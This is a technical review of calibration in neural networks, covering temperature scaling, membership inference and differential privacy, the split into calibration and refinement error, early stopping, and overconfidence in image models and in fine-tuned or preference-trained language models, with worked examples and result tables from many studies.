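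With $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.20 become 0.91, 0.85 and 0.33. A membership test that used a threshold of 0.98 can use 0.875 instead and flag the same examples. The likelihood-ratio test also gives the same results as long as the attacker scales the comparison networks in the same way, because this divides all the log-odds by 2.

Temperature scaling can still improve calibration on held-out data a good deal. Suppose a network makes every prediction with a confidence of 0.99, and is right on all training examples but only 91% of held-out ones. Scaling with $T = 2$ lowers the test ECE from 0.08 to almost zero, but raises the train ECE from 0.01 to 0.09. The network is now calibrated on held-out examples and underconfident on training examples, and the two groups are exactly as easy to separate as before.

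With more than two classes, dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ can change how images rank by true-class probability. Suppose one image's correct logit exceeds a single rival by 2 and all others by far more, while another image's correct logit exceeds each of nine rivals by 5. Their true-class probabilities are 0.88 and 0.94. With $T = 2$, they become 0.73 and 0.58, because the division gives the nine rivals much more total weight.

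The measured effects of raising the temperature vary. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), higher temperatures lowered the accuracy of membership tests on face and clothing classifiers trained to resist misleading images. *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) reports that a temperature of 10 weakened tests based on entropy or on the largest probability, but had no effect on a test that used the three largest probabilities. That temperature also raised the ECE to 0.51, which made the probabilities almost useless.

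*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that temperatures of 1.1 to 1.2 reduced a membership test's AUC by less than 2% on fine-tuned language models. A temperature of 1.5 reduced it by 8.8%, but made the generated text repetitive and incoherent. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) points out that an attacker who can see the logits can undo the scaling by multiplying them by the temperature.

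### Regularisation

Methods that act during training can reduce the per-example gap itself. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) repeated the likelihood-ratio test on networks with stronger regularisation. They added image rotation, colour changes and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. They also switched off 10% of units at random during training and doubled the weight decay. A third set of networks used a different architecture and combined similar measures with pre-training on ImageNet. The last column gives the share of members detected when 0.1% of non-members are wrongly flagged.

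| Data and training | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy | Members detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 0.003 | 0.227 | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 0.135 | 0.254 | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised and pre-trained | 0.121 | 0.165 | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 0.120 | 1.217 | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 0.801 | 1.204 | 68.2% | 3.1% |
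| CIFAR-100, regularised and pre-trained | 0.337 | 0.621 | 83.6% | 2.4% |

Regularisation cut the ratio of test loss to training loss on CIFAR-10 from 71 to 1.9, while the accuracy gap fell only from 6.3 to 4.7 percentage points. The typical true-class probability, calculated from the average loss, fell from 0.997 to 0.87 on members, but only from 0.80 to 0.78 on non-members. Members became harder to detect because the networks were less certain about them, not because predictions on new images improved.

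These figures are losses, so they do not directly show how test ECE changed. On CIFAR-10, test loss rose slightly even though accuracy also rose, which gives no sign of better calibration. Weight decay did lower test ECE in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, so one method can both narrow the gap between members and non-members and improve calibration, but a smaller gap does not guarantee better calibration. Pre-training substantially lowered the test loss and made members harder to detect.

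### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits the per-example gap by design. Yeom and colleagues proved that it keeps any membership test's advantage below $e^{\varepsilon}-1$. This bound is about 0.105 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but once $\varepsilon$ is above 0.69 it exceeds 1 and no longer limits the advantage. Leino and Fredrikson found that with large values of $\varepsilon$ sometimes used in practice, such as 16, their attack could be nearly as accurate as on an unprotected model. Small values weakened the attack but often made the model significantly less accurate.

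Private models can still be badly calibrated, as the language classifiers of Zhang and colleagues were. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) gives newer figures for handwritten digits, averaged over five runs. At three privacy settings, the standard private method had test errors of 0.060, 0.035 and 0.025, and ECEs of 0.034, 0.027 and 0.023. As accuracy improved, the ECE fell but grew as a share of the test error, from 57% to 92%. The paper's method lowered the ECE only modestly, to 0.030, 0.024 and 0.020.

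Temperature scaling suits this kind of model because its miscalibration is much the same on members and non-members. Zhang and colleagues used differentially private versions of it and of Platt scaling, a related method, so that the correction would not itself leak information about individuals. Across seven tasks, these corrections reduced the ECE by a factor of 3.1 on average, with at most a minor loss of accuracy.

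## Early stopping and temperature scaling: what can be corrected afterwards

Temperature scaling removed most of the private models' miscalibration without retraining them. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) worked out which part of a classifier's loss such a correction can remove, and used the result to decide when to stop training.

### Calibration error and refinement error

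Suppose the label of an input follows the class probabilities $q$ and a model predicts $p$. Write $\ell(p,q)$ for the expected loss. A loss is proper if no prediction does better than the true probabilities:

$$\ell(q,q) \leq \ell(p,q) \quad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability ($p = q$). Cross-entropy and the Brier score are strictly proper. The error rate is proper but not strictly proper, since predicting 0.7 or 0.99 for the more likely class gives the same number of mistakes. Focal loss is not proper, because its expected value is lowest at a prediction below the true probability.

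Now take all the inputs to which a model gives the same output $p$, and let $c$ be the true class frequencies among them. The expected loss on these inputs is

$$\ell(p,c) = \big[\ell(p,c) - \ell(c,c)\big] + \ell(c,c)$$

Averaged over all outputs, the bracket is the calibration error and the last term is the refinement error. For a proper loss, the bracket is never negative and is zero when $p = c$. Unlike ECE, this calibration error is measured in units of the loss and covers the probabilities of all the classes.

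If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to 100 inputs and 80 of them belong to the class, its cross-entropy is 0.545. Changing every 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.500, so the calibration error is 0.045 and the refinement error 0.500. A better model might split the same inputs into 50 that all belong to the class and 50 of which 30 do. With calibrated probabilities, its loss would be 0.337. No change to the first model's outputs can achieve this, because it gives all 100 inputs the same output.

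Berta and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If $f$ is the model and $g$ is any function that replaces its outputs with other probabilities, then

$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(f(X)),Y)\big]$$

and the calibration error is the model's loss minus this minimum. The best $g$ replaces each output with the true frequencies $c$. If $g$ may change the outputs only gradually and there are two classes, the reduction in loss is the post-processing gap of Błasiok and colleagues.

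Relabelling the outputs can therefore never lower the refinement error, but it can raise it by merging outputs that used to differ. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case of replacing every output with the overall class frequencies, which produces a model like the one that outputs 0.5 for every dog and cat.

### Two minima in one training run

Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tracked its calibration and refinement errors on validation images, which are held out from training and used to choose when to stop. The calibration error reached its minimum first and then rose while the refinement error was still falling. The total loss was lowest between the two minima, so stopping there minimised neither error. They trained the network without weight decay to exaggerate this effect.

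Their explanation is that once the network separates the training classes well, its train ECE can stay low only if its confidence is close to 1, which is too high for held-out images. Meanwhile, the network can still be learning features that help to tell the classes apart, which lowers the refinement error.

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, connect this more directly to memorisation. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 images labelled by human annotators, with about 40% of the labels wrong in the noisiest version. The network fitted the correctly labelled images earlier than the mislabelled ones, and the best temperature on held-out data rose with the number of epochs. They argue that once a network has fitted a mislabelled image, scaling up its last layer lowers the loss on that image but raises it on similar test images. The error rate can still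 fall as the network learns from the clean images. The timing fits this account, but the rising temperature alone does not show how much of the overconfidence comes from the mislabelled images.

### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling finds the temperature $T$ that minimises cross-entropy on held-out examples, then divides the logits of every later input by $T$.

Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and on every example the predicted class's logit is 4 higher than the other's. The network classifies all its training examples correctly, and 80% of held-out examples.

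| $T$ | Confidence | Held-out loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.600 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.818 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
| 2.89 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.531 | 0.371 |

The best temperature on the held-out data is 2.89, at which confidence equals accuracy. The training loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so fitting the temperature on training data would make the network more overconfident.

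The same problem arises if the network classifies every held-out example correctly. Berta and colleagues guard against it by mixing the uniform distribution into the corrected probabilities, with a weight of $1/(N+1)$ for $N$ held-out examples. They search for $1/T$ instead of $T$ because cross-entropy is convex in $1/T$. Its slope then changes sign only once, so repeatedly halving an interval finds the minimum quickly.

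### Stopping at the lowest refinement error

Berta and colleagues propose ignoring calibration error when choosing the epoch, since temperature scaling can remove most of it later. After each epoch, they fit a temperature on the validation set and record the remaining validation loss. This loss estimates the refinement error, assuming that scaling by a single temperature comes close to the best possible adjustment of the predicted probabilities. They keep the network from the epoch with the lowest estimate, along with its temperature. Fitting the temperature and measuring the loss on the same examples could bias the estimate, but splitting the validation set into five parts to avoid this did not improve the results.

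They tested the method on an 18-layer ResNet and a wide ResNet, with ten training runs per dataset. The table gives the test cross-entropy after temperature scaling for three stopping rules. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Network and data | Lowest loss | Highest accuracy | Lowest refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
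| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

Compared with stopping at the lowest loss, the method lowered the test loss by 2% to 4% on the CIFAR datasets and hardly at all on SVHN. After temperature scaling, the ECE was between 0.006 and 0.020 under all three stopping rules. Scaling therefore gave good calibration regardless of which rule was used, while the stopping rule brought a smaller improvement in the loss.

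Berta and colleagues also tested the method on 196 tabular datasets, using two kinds of neural network and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another. Choosing the epoch and settings by refinement error lowered the test loss on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, probably because the validation sets were too small to estimate the refinement error well.

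Ranjan and colleagues had already proposed choosing the epoch by the loss after correction, but they did not link this to refinement error. Their correction also averages the network's weights over all epochs so far. With about 17% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, choosing the epoch after this correction instead of before it reduced the test error from 27.1% to 24.8%. With the original labels, the test error was 9.1% either way. The improvement must come from the weight averaging, because temperature scaling does not change any predicted class. Ranjan and colleagues found that averaging also undid some of the memorisation of mislabelled images.

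### Why the minima differ in logistic regression

Berta and colleagues calculated both errors exactly in a simple model. The inputs form two Gaussian clusters of equal size and shape, one per class, and a logistic regression classifies them. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the model's logit within a class, and let $a$ be the distance between the two classes' average logits, divided by $s$. The error rate is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

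The refinement error also depends only on $a$, which stays the same when the weights grow. The calibration error is zero when $s = a$ and positive otherwise. For example, with $a = 2$ and $s = 4$, the model is wrong on 16% of new inputs and its logits are twice as large as they should be. Dividing them by $T = s/a = 2$ removes all the calibration error and leaves the refinement error unchanged.

Training does not force $s$ to equal $a$ when $a$ is at its best. Wu and colleagues proved that early-stopped gradient descent approaches the best possible cross-entropy as the data grow. But when the ratio of features to examples is fixed, calibration error and refinement error can reach their minima at different strengths of regularisation. In one case, with half as many features as examples and a best possible error of 10%, choosing the strength by refinement error and then rescaling lowered the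 cross-entropy by 2%. In other cases it lowered it by as much as 25%.

As regularisation weakens, the calibration error reaches its minimum before the refinement error if most features are about equally informative, as it did in the image networks. The order often reverses if only a few features are informative. The model is then still underconfident when the refinement error is lowest, so the best temperature at that point is below 1.

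### Whether overconfidence matters if rescaling removes it

If adjusting a single temperature after training can remove most of a network's overconfidence, there may be little point in preventing it during training. Wang, Feng and Zhang found in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that prevention can even make calibration worse after temperature scaling. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a smaller convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts. They compared ordinary cross-entropy with label smoothing, a penalty on large logits and focal loss. Each cell in the table gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs.

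| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.030 → 0.007 | 0.018 → 0.014 | 0.019 → 0.012 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 → 0.010 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.029 → 0.027 | 0.030 → 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.014 | 0.081 → 0.039 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.208 → 0.031 | 0.059 → 0.052 | 0.133 → 0.027 | 0.038 → 0.038 |

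Before temperature scaling, cross-entropy had the highest ECE on every dataset. After scaling, it had the lowest ECE on the three image datasets, tied with label smoothing on CIFAR-100, while the logit penalty had the lowest on 20 Newsgroups.

Wang and colleagues explain this by a loss of information. For each training image, they recorded the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly, as a measure of how hard the image was. With cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range and differed between easy and hard images. With label smoothing or the logit penalty, the largest logits fell within a narrow range where easy and hard images overlapped. The penalties lowered average confidence to the level of average accuracy without preserving the differences between images.

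ECE is a poor test of this explanation, because it can be zero even for a network that gives every image the same confidence. Losing information about which images are hard would increase the refinement error, which Wang and colleagues did not measure. They also chose the strength of each penalty by the test ECE before scaling, so other strengths might have done better after scaling. But stronger label smoothing led to worse ECE even with the best possible temperature.

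They then tried the opposite of a penalty, inverse focal loss. It usually made the networks more overconfident, but after temperature scaling their ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was lower than that of networks trained with cross-entropy.

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) gives the main theoretical argument for addressing calibration during training. It considers data in which some inputs could belong to either of two classes, and networks that fit every training label and whose outputs change little near each training example. Suppose there are 100 classes and an input is equally likely to belong to class A or class B. A network that has memorised a nearby example of class A gives A a large logit and may give B no larger a logit than the 98 unrelated classes. The best temperature for such inputs gives A its correct probability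 of 0.5 but spreads the other 0.5 evenly over the remaining 99 classes, so B gets about 0.005. The expected cross-entropy is 2.99, compared with 0.69 for the true probabilities.

Chidambaram and Ge proved that this excess grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, even if the temperature is chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities. They also proved that the excess stays bounded for a version of mixup that blends more than two examples, under further assumptions about the data. The first result does not contradict those of Wang and colleagues, because in this example the confidence in A is right and the ECE is zero.

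Their experiments are less convincing. On two overlapping Gaussian classes, they report a test loss of 3.73 after temperature scaling and 0.75 with mixup. A very high temperature would give each class a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, so the temperature they used cannot have been well fitted. Several of their losses on images are also higher than a uniform guess would give.

Corrections made during training can also overlap with those made afterwards. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (2024) shows that, for two classes, focal loss is a proper loss combined with a fixed adjustment of the probabilities that closely resembles temperature scaling. Part of the benefit of focal loss may therefore come from a built-in temperature that is not fitted to the data.

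In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including classifying mammograms and ordinary photographs, and tested them on data from the original source and on shifted data, such as images from different scanners. After recalibration, no training loss consistently beat cross-entropy. Without recalibration, for networks trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with a reward for high entropy gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks.

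This supports a weaker conclusion than Wang and colleagues draw, namely that penalising confidence is usually unnecessary if held-out data are available for recalibration, but useful if they are not. Changing the training method also requires retraining and can lower accuracy, as Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *h-calibration*. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, focal loss reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.6% to 60.4%. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches by fitting a correction during training, without a separate held-out set.

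### What one temperature cannot fix

A single temperature changes every prediction by the same rule, but errors can differ between groups of examples. Suppose a network classifies equal numbers of scans from two hospitals. Its confidence is 0.98 and its accuracy 0.80 at the first hospital, while its confidence and accuracy are both 0.88 at the second. The best temperature for all the scans is about 2.04, which lowers confidence to 0.88 at the first hospital and 0.73 at the second. The average loss falls from 0.59 to 0.48, but the ECE rises from 0.09 to 0.11 because the network is now underconfident at the second hospital.

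More flexible corrections can fix some of these errors. Vector scaling fits a separate scale and offset for each class, and matrix scaling also lets each class's logit affect the others. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) describes parameterised temperature scaling as using a small network to choose a temperature for each example from its logits.

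*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) argues for calibrating during training because later corrections have few parameters. *CalArena*, which covers nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, suggests that adding parameters is not enough. Matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes, but it hardly improved on a single temperature because it overfitted the held-out data. A version with the same number of parameters but carefully chosen regularisation ranked first. On multiclass image tasks, it beat close to 95% of the competing methods on average, measured by Brier score. Binning methods often reduced ECE but worsened the Brier score.

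A correction also depends on the data used to fit it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends refitting the temperature when the data change, which requires new labelled examples. As a partial substitute, Roschewitz and colleagues enlarged the held-out set by about a tenth with unrelated photographs of textures. This improved the calibration of single networks on shifted data, but on several tasks it worsened calibration on data from the original source.

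Correcting a network's outputs cannot restore refinement lost through memorisation. Nakkiran and Bansal's network classified some new cats as objects after memorising noisy labels. If it gives those cats the same output as real ships and trucks, no correction to that output can separate them. Temperature scaling can lower the network's confidence to match its accuracy, but it leaves the mistakes in place.

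## Pretrained image models and fine-tuned language models

Most of the networks described so far were trained many times on the same few thousand or tens of thousands of examples. Large models are now usually pre-trained on a huge general dataset and then fine-tuned on a much smaller one. Language models are trained on most of their pre-training text only once. If repetition damages calibration, pre-training should do little harm and fine-tuning more.

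### Image models on ImageNet

The results of Guo and colleagues had suggested that larger and more accurate networks would be worse calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families, including these:

- Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer do without convolutions, the small sliding filters of a ResNet. They had pre-training on large labelled datasets.
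- BiT is a ResNet with the same kind of pre-training.
- ResNeXt-WSL learned from the hashtags on billions of social media images.
- SimCLR is a ResNet with pre-training on unlabelled images.
- CLIP learned from images paired with text and identified ImageNet classes from their names alone.
- AlexNet, from 2012, was the first convolutional network to win the ImageNet challenge.

All the models except CLIP were trained on ImageNet, either from the start or in fine-tuning. Vision transformers, MLP-Mixer and BiT were both more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks Guo and colleagues studied, so higher accuracy did not generally come with worse calibration.

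Within most families, larger models tended to have a higher ECE after temperature scaling but a lower error rate. At any given accuracy, though, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, and changing the size of a BiT network could not remove this difference.

The amount of pre-training data had no consistent effect on calibration. The table gives the ECE of two BiT networks after temperature scaling.

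| Pre-training images | Smaller network (R50x1) | Larger network (R101x3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

Temperature scaling removes most general overconfidence, so these figures cannot show whether more data reduced it. In a more informative experiment, Minderer and colleagues kept the number of pre-training steps constant and changed only the number of images. Calibration did not change significantly. With fewer images, each one was repeated more often, so repetition in pre-training did no visible harm to calibration in this experiment. All the networks then had the same fine-tuning on ImageNet, which may have mattered more for their confidence on ImageNet pictures.

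Minderer and colleagues conclude, mostly by elimination, that architecture is a major influence on calibration, since size and pre-training did not explain the differences between model families. Minderer and colleagues also warn that the number of bins can reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and ECE. With 400 predictions in a bin, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.02 between confidence and accuracy if half the predictions are right, but only 0.004 if 99% are. With many bins, a less accurate network can therefore look worse calibrated than it is.

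Newer image models have moved towards underconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while a vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt was underconfident, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.016. On a newly collected ImageNet test set, accuracy was lower and therefore closer to the recent models' confidence, which reduced their ECE by 0.022 to 0.037.

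The recent models differ from the older ones in design, pre-training and regularisation, so the comparison does not show which difference made the recent models underconfident. Label smoothing and mixup also made smaller networks underconfident, so regularisation is a plausible cause. How architecture affects calibration also depends on the task. After fine-tuning on four medical image datasets, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet.

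### Language models as classifiers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so it is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, where the correct class is the token that actually comes next. Pre-training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as training an image classifier, and calibration has the same meaning.

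Multiple-choice questions reduce the problem to a few classes. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, compute the confidence in option $j$ from the probabilities $\pi$ that the model gives to the four answer letters after reading the question $x$:

$$\hat p_j(x) = \frac{\pi(j \mid x)}{\pi(A\mid x)+\pi(B\mid x)+\pi(C\mid x)+\pi(D\mid x)}$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to A, 0.10 to B, 0.06 to C, 0.04 to D and the remaining 0.50 to other tokens, its confidence in A is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Comparing these confidences with the share of correct answers gives an ordinary ECE.

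Free-form answers need another step, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* samples 50 answers to each question, groups those that mean the same, and takes the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 0.70.

### Base models

A base model is a language model before any fine-tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* covers more than 650 evaluations of base and fine-tuned models on trivia, factual questions and mathematics. The models came from several developers and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were neither better nor worse calibrated than less accurate ones.

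A simple explanation is that training repeated little data, as with the vision transformer that trained on fresh images. A passage is held-out data until the model first trains on it, so confident mistakes on it produce large losses, and the next training steps lower the model's confidence. When the passage is repeated, the model has already adjusted to it, so the correction is weaker.

A few repetitions seem to do little damage. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier studied pre-training with limited text. They found that a few passes over the same text lowered the loss almost as much as an equal amount of new text, but the benefit of further passes fell sharply.

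However, the evaluations of base models compare finished models, so they do not isolate the effect of seeing text once. Base models can also be miscalibrated even when training text is not repeated. They were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. The most common answer to a school-level problem was nearly always right, but its share of the sampled answers was much lower than its accuracy.

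*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains this with a theorem that extends the work of Błasiok and colleagues. A model is calibrated over groups of answers exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence in the largest group would lower its loss. Pre-training should find such adjustments only if the model can compute, from the question alone, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is feasible when the question asks for a capital city, but not when it requires a long calculation. The researchers tested this explanation by training small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers. Calibration tended to be worse when these predictions were worse.

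### Repeated passes in fine-tuning

Berta and colleagues note that many models are well calibrated after single-pass pre-training but lose that calibration in fine-tuning, which usually takes several passes over the data. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this loss in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They compared the model after three passes with the model after ten.

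| | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| ECE | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| AUC of a membership test based on the loss | 0.585 | 0.722 |

After ten passes, accuracy had held up, but perplexity on the test solutions was about 4.5 times as high. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so that loss rose by about 1.5. The membership test also separated 500 training examples from 500 unseen ones much better, which is independent evidence that the model had memorised more.

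Ruan and colleagues attribute the rising loss to training data that contains only one or a few of the many valid solutions a problem can have. Each training step raises the probability of the recorded token and lowers that of every alternative, including tokens that would begin an equally good solution. After many passes, the model assigns a much higher probability to one solution than to the others. If the test set contains a different solution, the loss is high even when the model reaches the right answer. In the residual networks on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the extra loss came only from wrong predictions. A rising loss on worked solutions is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence in the final answer, and the ECE is needed to show that overconfidence.

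The confidence used in that ECE is the average probability of all the tokens in a generated solution, so it can be high even when the model is unsure of the decisive token. If 99 tokens have a probability of 1 and the decisive one has a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.995. Some of the ECE of 0.145 after three passes may come from this way of measuring confidence. The increase to 0.204 is more informative because the measure is the same at both points. After ten passes, most solutions had a confidence above 0.9.

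The comparison is also limited because the later model had taken more training steps and its learning rate had fallen further. More passes over the data always mean either more steps or, if the number of steps is fixed, fewer different examples.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, came closest to varying the number of passes alone. They fine-tuned models separately for one, two, four and eight passes over the same 5,000 examples, each time with a complete learning-rate schedule. They used two 8-billion-parameter models and four business tasks, with training answers that had passed a quality check. Validation loss was lowest by about the second pass and then rose in every case, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while task scores stayed level or improved. The training answers contained little noise, so noisy labels probably did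 not cause the loss to rise.

In all 12 comparisons, training on 10,000 different examples gave a lower validation loss than training for the same number of steps on 5,000 repeated examples. The loss was 16% lower on average.

Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions and tested it on difficult mathematics and science questions. They kept the number of training steps at 51,200 while varying the number of different examples and the number of passes over them. After one pass over 51,200 examples, the model's top prediction matched 75.7% of the tokens in a sample of its training data, and its accuracy on the test questions was 17.2%. After 32 passes over 1,600 examples, its top prediction matched 100% of the tokens, and its test accuracy was 38.8%. Part of the gain came from completing more answers, as the single-pass models completed only 24% of theirs and the 32-pass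 models about 89%.

With more passes, the loss on held-out solutions rose while the entropy of the predictions fell. This implies growing overconfidence, even without an ECE measurement. If a model's probabilities are correct, its average loss equals its average entropy, because both average $-\log p$ with the same weights. A loss well above the entropy means the model predicts the next token less well than its probabilities imply. However, this comparison concerns the tokens of the recorded solutions, and a model can be badly calibrated on those while its final answers improve.

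| Study | Held constant | Changes along with the passes | Effect of more passes on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Training examples | Steps and learning rate | ECE and loss rise |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Training examples, type of schedule | Steps | Loss rises after about two passes |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | Steps | Number of different examples | Loss rises, entropy falls |

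Together, these results are good evidence that repeated passes over the training data cause overconfidence about tokens, but the evidence for overconfidence about answers comes mainly from one comparison in one model.

Like calibration, how well a confidence score separates good answers from bad ones can change between passes. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured this for several scores after each of ten passes, using the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The ratio fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass to the next, and the best confidence score to use depended on the number of passes.

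Ruan and colleagues reduced the damage by applying what amounts to focal loss with $\gamma = 1$ to each token. After ten passes, accuracy on GSM8K was again 76.4%, but test perplexity was less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Training on what the model already knows

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that repetition was less harmful to calibration on facts the model could only memorise than on facts it already knew. They sorted the training questions of OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets with different mixtures of known and unknown questions.

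Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose. With only known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing, whereas accuracy and confidence rose together with only unknown questions.

The absence of training mistakes can explain this result, because a model that starts with nearly every training answer right has almost no losses to limit its logits. Unknown questions produce such losses until the model has learned the answers. The amount memorised cannot explain the result, because the model hardly needs to memorise an answer it already gives. In the CIFAR networks, too, confidence probably rose mostly on images the network did not need to memorise.

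Leaving out a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues instead applied label smoothing only to questions with a low training loss, which they treated as known, and updated the loss threshold during training. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and temperature scaling.

| Data | Test error, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, selective smoothing |
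|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 15.2% | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.6% | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.048 |
| Winogrande, small | 22.0% | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| Winogrande, medium | 15.5% | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.041 |
| BoolQ | 9.9% | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.020 |

Selective smoothing left accuracy the same or slightly higher on all five datasets. After ordinary fine-tuning, the ECE was close to the test error on most of them. The small vision transformer's ECE approached the same limit when it was trained repeatedly on the same images.

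Temperature scaling does surprisingly poorly compared with most of the image experiments. Small validation sets may be part of the reason, as the smaller Winogrande set had only 80 validation questions, but BoolQ had 1,000. The advantage over a well-fitted temperature may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

### Training on preferences and rewards

Many language models are trained further to produce responses people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to score responses as people would, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of responses, each marked with the one a person preferred. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RLHF, and they found the same in models from other developers.

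Rewards can cause overconfidence without any memorisation, because they change which probabilities are best. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and each right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that answers A with probability $p$ and B otherwise earns on average

$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

This is highest at $p = 1$, whereas the expected cross-entropy is lowest at $p = 0.6$. Unlimited fresh data would not change that. RLHF usually adds a penalty for moving far from the original model, which limits the effect.

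Xiao and colleagues describe a similar problem in preference training, called preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, the trained model may favour it almost always. They suggest that the same happens with multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. Memorisation may contribute here too. DPO uses a logistic loss on pairs that usually have a single recorded preference, and a model that fits every pair can keep lowering this loss by widening the gap between the two responses.

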